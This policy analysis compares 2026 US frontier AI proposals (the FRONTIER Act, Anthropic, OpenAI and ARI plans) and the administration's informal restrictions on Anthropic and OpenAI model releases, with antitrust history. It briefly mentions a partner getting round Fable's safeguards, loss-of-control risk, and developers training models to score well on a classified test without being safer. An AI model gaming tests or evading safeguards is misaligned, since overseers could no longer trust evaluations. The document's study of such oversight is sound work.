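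In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require large frontier developers to register with the Commerce Department. A developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but it would not have to wait for approval, as it would under a licence. The statement would give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company would renew it every year. The department would publish a list of companies that had filed.

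The duty would apply to companies that had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Over the previous three years, they must also have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not use them to extend the duty to smaller companies.

| | A licence as proposed in 2023 | Registration under the FRONTIER Act |
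|---|---|---|
| What must the developer do? | Satisfy a regulator that it meets safety standards | File specified information and pay a fee |
| Can the regulator refuse? | Yes | The bill gives it no power to refuse |
| What could a rival contest? | Possibly the applicant's safety | Little beyond the accuracy of the statement |
| What happens if the developer breaks the rules? | It could lose the right to operate | It pays $10,000 a day, and a court could order it to comply |

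Registration gives an incumbent very little to capture. Officials could perhaps delay a company by calling its statement incomplete, but the bill lists the required contents, so the company could show that it had supplied them. The fee would cover only the cost of running the register. The penalty is also small. A company that went unregistered for a full year would owe $3.65 million, or about 1 percent of what the smallest covered developer spends on AI in an average year.

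But registration alone would do little for safety, because a company could file an accurate statement and then release a dangerous model. The bill therefore adds other duties, including annual audits, which would cost far more than filing. It also creates a licence, but for the independent verifiers that would assess the largest developers.

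## Proposals to test frontier models and block unsafe ones

Registration is the lightest duty in the FRONTIER Act, which also requires outsiders to examine the largest developers. Several other proposals from 2026 would similarly let a company start building frontier models without a licence but require outsiders to test the models or inspect the company's safety practices. The proposals differ most over what should happen when an examiner finds a serious danger.

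Three proposals for testing frontier models appeared within nine days in June. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, asking Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

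Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on June 10. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay explaining the thinking behind the framework, chief executive Amodei wrote that frontier models, "like airplanes, should be required to go through technical testing and auditing", and named the FAA as a model for the regulator.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. Trahan is one of its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) set out a more demanding plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

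### What each text would require

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers does it cover? | Those that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure | Those that use more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for richer companies | Those that use at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training |
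| Who examines them? | An independent evaluator | CAISI before release, and private auditors every year | A licensed verifier, for the largest developers | The government, with private verifiers possibly joining later |
| Who chooses the examiner? | The developer, or possibly the government by random assignment | The developer chooses its auditor | The developer | In the final phase, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another |
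| Could the government stop a release? | Yes, by one of several routes | No | Only if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Yes, but an emergency order soon needs a court's support |
| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law replaces those on the same risks | States may not impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers | States may set stricter rules |

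Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would test its own models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish its own review. The evaluator would have to state any disagreement with the developer's main claims in that review.

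The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a report about it on release and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers, which must register, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether they have followed it. The top tier consists of companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They must hire a licensed verifier, which assesses at least every six months whether the company's precautions are good enough.

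The difference between these two checks matters because a company can fully comply with a weak safety plan. The auditor would report that the company had complied, but only the verifier would have to judge the plan itself.

### What would stop a dangerous model

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. The developer would decide whether to release a model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Before 1962, American drug law similarly let a company sell a new drug if the FDA missed its deadline, but the FDA could block the drug before then, a power CAISI would not have.

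The deadline would protect a newcomer from the kind of delay airline applicants suffered at the CAB. But as Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, it would also weaken the check whenever CAISI was short of staff. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. That would still prevent endless delay, and developers would have less to gain from an underfunded evaluator.

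Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for enforcement. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified or not independent, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

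Anthropic's framework is less like FAA certification than the comparison implies. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, but the framework doesn't make developers wait for approval before each release.

One of Anthropic's options would require the agency to go to court for any penalty or ban. Another would forbid it to act on its own judgment of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but a lenient evaluator could then leave the agency with no grounds to act, even if its own experts thought the model dangerous.

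The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers over any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

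An order would go through two stages:

- A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.
- A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, each time on a new finding that the danger was still imminent.

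Courts could review only constitutional claims until the order became final, so a developer could lose about six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. But the plan would also halt further development or release while a safeguard's adequacy was in dispute. Without a deadline for settling such disputes, these halts could become a slow and effective way to hold back a company.

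The FRONTIER Act is weak on dangers that are serious but not imminent. A developer that received a critical assessment would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not filing these replies, but none for openly rejecting its advice. The Commerce Department could perhaps make some corrections mandatory by regulation.

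### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is closer to the FDA's approach than to the FAA's, which requires a catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable however useful the aircraft is.

The test could also bring market considerations back into the decision. Suppose a new model would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $50 billion, so the model would pass. But if a competitor already sold a model that provided 90 percent of those benefits, the new model would add only $20 billion, and a verifier that counted only the added benefit could fail it.

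The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a new model's benefits or only those that existing models don't already provide. Counting only the added benefits would make each new competitor harder to justify, much as existing service counted against a new airline. A verifier could reduce this bias by subtracting the risk that existing models already pose, but Congress could avoid most of the problem by ruling out comparisons with products already on the market.

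The test also favours optimistic forecasts, because a large enough predicted benefit could justify almost any risk, and developers know most about what their models might earn or discover.

### Applying the five questions

The answers differ little between the four plans, but the verifiers' licence in the FRONTIER Act needs its own column.

| Question | AI developers under the four plans | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
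|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need or safety? | Safety, though the FRONTIER Act also counts benefits | Independence and adequate methods |
| May rivals object that they would lose business? | No plan gives them this right | No |
| Are numbers, prices, territory or output fixed? | No | No |
| Does the permission attach to a firm, a product or an activity? | No ordinary permission, but duties on developers and their models | A firm |
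| Is the standard published, so that whoever meets it is entitled to permission? | Only in part, because regulators would write most standards later | Not yet, and each applicant would propose its own methods |

Under each of the plans, a developer would not ordinarily need the government's permission, so officials could not turn it down for lack of demand, as they could an airline applying for a route certificate. This makes the plans less useful for excluding competitors than the licences that Altman and Microsoft proposed in 2023, but also weaker as protection against a developer that ignores the findings.

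Licensing verifiers could itself create a bottleneck. Once the system was running, a company that grew into the top tier would have 90 days to hire a licensed verifier. If the department had licensed only two or three, they could charge high fees, and established developers might already have taken up most of their time. The bill does require GAO to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and any barriers to entering the business.

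### Private verifiers and what they have to gain

Proposals to license private regulators predate these bills. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments set the results they wanted and license private bodies to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these bodies, and the bodies would compete to find better methods. The FRONTIER Act adopts much of this design, since a would-be verifier must submit its own tests and methods for approval. Amodei also mentions regulatory markets as an alternative to government testing.

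Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by an authorised private body would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This might attract companies that would fight a compulsory rule. But the protection could become nearly as valuable as a licence if customers and insurers avoided any developer without it, and the most lenient certifier would then be the most attractive to developers.

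Anthropic and ARI both reject legal immunity for developers that comply. The FRONTIER Act protects the verifiers instead. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few companies might be willing to verify models, but this much protection removes an important reason for them to be careful. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners check the same risks, and reduce it once the public depends mainly on private verifiers.

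The department would still have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a good enough solution. This would give verifiers a reason to report doubts. The threat would be more convincing if several other verifiers could take over the work.

### How developers could still influence the result

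Private AI verifiers would be more independent than the Boeing unit that makes findings for the FAA, because they would not be the developer's employees. But unlike that unit, they would have competitors, which would put them under pressure because a developer could choose a more lenient verifier. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

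ARI goes furthest in separating verifiers from their clients. At first, government examiners would do all the verification. Once enough qualified private verifiers existed, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In a possible third phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, and there would be a review if their findings differed markedly. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would have to rotate, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

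The small number of clients limits how well that last rule could work. If five developers paid equal fees, even a verifier that served all five and had no other business would get 20 percent of its income from each. A limit below 20 percent would force it to find other work.

The small number of frontier developers also strengthens the case for using government examiners. The FAA delegates partly because it lacks staff, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers and argues that the government could probably examine them itself sooner than it could build a private industry to do so. ARI accepts this for now but expects that the government may eventually need help with the workload.

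Government examiners would depend on developers too. To test a frontier model, an agency needs access to it, knowledge of current methods, and people who have built similar systems. Most of those people work for the developers. OpenAI proposes that experts spend temporary "tours of duty" at CAISI. Khan thinks some such movement is almost unavoidable, but criticises the plan for omitting rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon an official may return to industry. ARI would restrict such moves for both government and private examiners. Anthropic suggests a waiting period as a possible safeguard, but only for evaluators.

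Poor access to information was a central failure in the certification of the 737 MAX, and the FRONTIER Act deals with this problem fairly well. A verifier could ask for unredacted records, speak to staff and inspect systems throughout the year, though it would still need to know what to ask for. It would also have to report any material limit on its access.

Developers' influence over the tests may matter more than any of this. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI) and would use measurements the developers supplied. Khan warns that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." A developer that helped design the test could keep its own model's weaknesses out of it without asking an official for a favour.

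A leading developer could also make the test expensive for others. Under ARI's plan, the government could raise the required standard after one developer had shown that a stronger precaution was feasible, and the public's margin of safety could never fall below its previous level. The rule would stop companies from weakening their promises. But a leading developer could adopt a costly precaution and then press the government to require it of everyone, a strategy Salop and Scheffman call raising rivals' costs. Regulators would need to ask how much each new requirement added to safety and whether a cheaper method could achieve the same.

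State laws could provide some protection against a weak federal regulator. If Congress overrides them, a company that weakens the federal rule also escapes the state rules. Khan points to a more immediate danger in OpenAI's plan, that Congress might end the state laws before CAISI has developed the tests meant to replace them.

### Do the rules protect the leading companies?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Amodei's proposal was sure to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, the newsletter writer Saanya Ojha explains the worry that big labs can hire lawyers, auditors and former regulators, while smaller labs struggle with the cost. Ojha responds that a model able to increase biological or cyber risks should not reach the public on its developer's judgment alone.

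That is a good reason to have a rule, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden. The size thresholds better address the worry about small companies. The 1938 airline law and the cement rules put heavier burdens on newcomers than on incumbents, whereas the AI plans would place their heaviest duties on OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers from the start, and would cover models already in use.

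How much protection the thresholds give depends on where they are set. Suppose outside examination cost $50 million a year. That would add 1.5 percent to the AI spending of the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which would have averaged about $3.3 billion a year. It would equal 5 percent of research spending for a company just above Anthropic's research-spending line, and half the training budget of a company at ARI's line of $100 million in training costs. Examining a smaller developer would probably cost less, but ARI's threshold could allow much more hardship than its description of "well-resourced" developers suggests.

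The plans would also affect small companies before they reached a threshold. Khan calls the audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier. Investors would take the future cost into account, and a start-up might have to rebuild its security and testing within months of becoming a serious competitor. For a company that could raise billions of dollars, the fees would probably matter less than any delay. The FRONTIER Act would seldom cause a delay, because developers would not need approval before release.

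Some developers could escape the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties even though their models were just as dangerous. The Act's top tier covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a company could spend $20 billion on research over three years and still avoid the licensed verifier because it had sold very little. Anthropic's framework would cover that company because it requires only high revenue or high spending.

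Companies could also try to influence changes to the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover the developers whose work posed catastrophic risks. The department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A company just inside the top tier would have a reason to lobby for a higher threshold. This would be corrosive capture, and it could help smaller competitors at the leaders' expense.

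Better training methods could make the fixed lower limit a problem even without lobbying. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later. The new model would fall outside the FRONTIER Act, including its emergency powers, but would still be above Anthropic's compute threshold. Both Anthropic and ARI suggest eventually using a model's capabilities to decide whether the rules apply. That would track the danger more closely, but a company could dispute a capability test result more easily than a count of operations.

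The evidence so far does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Amodei says Anthropic intends to back its proposals with substantial money, so it is trying to influence policy deliberately and openly. But nobody has shown that the proposed rules would harm the public, and the leading companies disagree about them. Anthropic supports a power to block its own models, while OpenAI opposes giving CAISI such a power. The evidence of self-interest would be stronger if a developer lobbied for a costly test that only its own methods could pass, or for a threshold just above its own size.

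### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

In their 2024 paper on approval regulation for frontier AI, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell identified several problems with copying the FDA. The product is hard to define because a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, whereas a drug keeps the same molecule. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms. The risks can also spread beyond the user, and many companies may help build, modify and supply one system.

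The 2026 proposals deal with some of these problems. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing a model's weights or adding a feature that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An emergency order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The bill, ARI's plan and Anthropic's framework all address models that a company uses only internally. The FDA's power over sales would be a poor guide for these models, because they could cause harm before their developers offered them to anyone.

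Some of the dangers have also become easier to see. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei says Anthropic previously asked only for transparency because binding rules might have missed the real dangers, but he now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate.

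This is more convincing for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Khan says there are still no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that even tests for cyber and weapons risks lack agreed standards. That makes the FRONTIER Act's balancing test especially hard to apply, since it requires verifiers to weigh probabilities they may have no sound way to estimate. Limits on specific capabilities or requirements for specific safeguards would give developers a standard they could build to.

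Carpenter and Ezell also suggested that approval might work best in an industry with few firms. Frontier AI is such an industry, and a regulator with only five or so developers to examine could come to know each of them well. But in Carpenter's model of drug approval, familiarity favours established companies, so a new developer would start at a disadvantage unless the regulator published its tests and let newcomers try them well before release.

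## Government control of model releases without published standards

While companies and Congress debated these proposals, the Trump administration began to intervene in releases. In June 2026 it ordered restrictions that took Anthropic's two most powerful models out of use, and OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. Congress had passed no law on when a frontier model is safe enough to release. Critics call this de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government consent that no statute requires.

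### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Officials worried about cyberattacks because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding security flaws in software.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The agencies also had to set a threshold on the test above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with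 other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together.

The order ruled out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also created no right enforceable in court, so a developer that joined couldn't use it to sue over a delay. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not have made the reviews compulsory without statutory authority, and the order invoked none.

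### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear this release would be the first test of the new order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

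Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the conflicting accounts the two sides later gave. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the method made a cyberweapon usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

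Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that Fable's safeguards had been tested for thousands of hours before release, partly with the US government. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. The government has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute.

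The legal basis was also unclear. Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and it has often used this power to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Rozenshtein finds the use of export law plausible on its face but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

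On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

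### OpenAI waits for clearance

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it announced a limited preview instead. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the change and knew which partners would take part. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI argued that this should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

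According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI released the models widely the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The term "de facto licensing" fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Commerce gave Anthropic a formal order that, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), required US approval for use by foreign nationals. That was a licence requirement in law, although a court might have found that Commerce lacked the power to impose it. OpenAI received only a request, but it delayed its launch until officials were satisfied. It probably had Anthropic's experience in mind, though it also expected cooperation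 to be the quickest route to a full release.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may accurately describe the law, but OpenAI did not launch GPT-5.6 widely until the government had agreed.

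Companies also faced public pressure to join the voluntary reviews. On June 24, Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was calling on Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had done.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the cyber test and its threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

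On August 4, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Nvidia. They planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

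There are good reasons to keep part of the review process secret. A detailed description of the cyber test could help an attacker, and developers might train their models to do well on the test without making them safer. But the government could publish deadlines, the grounds for delaying a release and the way to contest a decision without revealing information that would help an attacker.

Secrecy is hardest on developers of open models. Unlike Anthropic with Fable, they can't withdraw a model after release, so they need to know beforehand whether the government is likely to object. Semafor pointed out that companies that had not been briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

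### How close this comes to an entry licence

The five questions give different answers for the order as written and for what the government did in June and July.

| Question | The June executive order | The restrictions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need or safety? | Neither, as review is voluntary and concerns hacking ability | Safety, to the satisfaction of officials |
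| May rivals object that they would lose business? | No | No, but another company's report of a flaw could prompt action |
| Are numbers, prices, territory or output fixed? | No, though the government helps choose early users | No limit on developers or prices, but temporary limits on customers |
| Does the permission attach to a firm, a product or an activity? | No permission required, and review applies to a model | Named models |
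| Is the standard published, so that whoever meets it is entitled to permission? | No, the threshold is classified | No |

The government's stated concern was security, and nobody suggested that the market already had enough AI models. On the first two questions, the practice is therefore closer to safety certification than to an airline route certificate. But a manufacturer that meets the FAA's standards is entitled to a type certificate, while Anthropic and OpenAI had no published standard they could show their models met. They depended on officials' discretion, much as airline applicants depended on the CAB's judgment of public need.

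The limits on customers also resemble the restrictions on goods and routes in trucking certificates. Officials who approve an AI company's customers one at a time control how much of the market it can serve. Safety could justify this if some customers were likely to misuse the model, but the government has not published the test it applied to customers.

Safety regulators sometimes have to act quickly, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX. Sudden use of an emergency power does not by itself make it an entry licence. But Boeing had public design rules to meet before its aircraft could fly again, while Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get Fable back.

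### How favour or retaliation could enter

The simplest way for officials to help or harm an AI company is to delay a model's release, which would not require them to reject the model or even give a reason. Delay matters because a frontier model may lead the market only briefly. Suppose a model would earn an extra $500 million a month for four months, until a competitor released a better one. If officials held it back for a month and the competitor kept to its schedule, the developer would lose $500 million.

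Officials could also favour a company by telling it more about the threshold, which would let it plan a release while its rivals guessed. Critics cited by Nolan (2026) in *Fortune* warned that secrecy might let the government decide who got a head start. The choice of early users could affect competition in other industries too, since a bank or software company with early access could fix its security flaws first. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two hypothetical scenarios. In one, an administration gives the latest model to one political party before an election and withholds it from the other. In the other, officials secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of its release.

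The evidence of actual retaliation concerns Anthropic. In February the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company, according to the R Street Institute. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, calls the sanctions clear retaliation and reports that a court temporarily blocked them.

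That dispute makes the June order look suspicious. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to reject Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If Anthropic was right that those models could find the same flaws, the government still has to explain why it restricted only Fable and Mythos.

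But some evidence also points away from retaliation. The complaint reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor that stood to lose if Anthropic did badly. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and it also restrained OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon contract for classified work after Anthropic's negotiations broke down. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The public record makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation against Anthropic, but it doesn't establish the motive. Nobody has shown that another company got its model cleared as a favour.

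The evidence that the industry captured the process is weaker still. Both companies objected to the restrictions. There are signs that the industry influenced the rules. The three leading labs commented on the draft framework, and Chatham House notes that the White House reportedly shortened the review period in the June order from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. A shorter review would save developers time but wouldn't keep anyone out of the market. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter article, speculates that Anthropic might count the ban as a partial win because it set a precedent for licensing, which the newsletter accuses the company of wanting. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe models. But it asked for a transparent process set by statute and protested against this order, so the theory rests on a guess about its motives.

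### A law, fewer controls or private talks

Writers who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have described the practice in similar terms. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, argued that the June order was really creating an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both regard the practice as de facto licensing.

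The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These safeguards would make the power harder to abuse while still letting the government stop a dangerous release.

Cato's Juan Londoño considers approval before release a bad way to govern AI. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he nevertheless argues that a formal process like the FDA's would be better than the current one, because regulators would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks and places clear limits on regulators. In August, he added in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*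 (2026) that the government could publish its definitions and criteria while keeping sensitive details secret.

Londoño is probably too confident in the FDA model. The FDA has a detailed statute, but its voucher programme still created a faster route with vague criteria. Londoño also concludes that companies refusing the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic's case is poor evidence for that, because the company had taken part in tests with the government and the dispute was about a flaw found after release.

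The administration prefers informal cooperation, which lets officials adapt quickly as models change and handle classified information in private. This approach also avoids a formal licensing agency, which Trump's allies oppose. The process was fairly quick for GPT-5.6, which reached the public 13 days after the preview began. But informal cooperation works best for companies that officials already know and trust, and a company that falls out with them has little protection. Several of the bills in Congress would write standards and a right of appeal into law.

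### Who should run a permanent system

By July the administration was considering a more formal arrangement, an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would use.

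Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal that week. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Support from the leading companies might make such a body easier to create, but it is also a reason to look closely at who would control it.

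Industry funding could give the body better equipment and more expert staff than a government agency could afford. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, so each would pay a large share of the body's budget and could threaten to withhold the money. Compulsory fees would reduce that danger, but a newcomer might still need approval from a body that its competitors paid for and helped to run. If release depended on that approval, established developers could use the body to exclude rivals as effectively as the trucking industry did through the ICC.

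Wall Street's involvement might help with cybersecurity tests, since banks want to be safe from cyberattacks and have less reason than AI companies to favour lenient tests. Banks have no similar reason to insist on strict tests for biological weapons, or to care about keeping the market open to new AI developers. The SEC would need enough technical knowledge to reject a standard that was too weak or needlessly expensive, but its expertise is in securities.

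Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an independent government agency instead. Public funding would remove the companies' direct control over the budget, and independence from the White House could make it harder for a president to punish a particular developer. But the agency would still depend on the industry for knowledge and staff, as CAISI would under OpenAI's plan. The CAB was also independent, and it still protected incumbents.

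## Coordinated AI pauses and exemptions from antitrust law

The Civil Aeronautics Board protected incumbents mainly by keeping out new airlines, but in the early 1970s it also let the largest airlines agree to fly less. This is the closest parallel in airline regulation to the idea of AI companies slowing down together, which several leading ones endorsed in September 2026. Competitors that agree to produce less, or to release new products later, risk breaking antitrust law. They can ask the government for an exemption or for a law that imposes the slowdown on everyone.

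### Airlines that agreed to fly less

Regulated airlines competed by adding flights, and around 1970 a recession and the first jumbo jets left them with far more seats than passengers. American, TWA and United asked the Board to let them cut flights jointly. In August 1971 the Board approved cuts on four long routes, including New York–Los Angeles and New York–San Francisco. Under the Federal Aviation Act, its approval exempted such agreements from antitrust law, much as Congress had exempted the truckers' rate bureaus. After the oil embargo of October 1973, airlines agreed to cuts on more routes, now also to save fuel.

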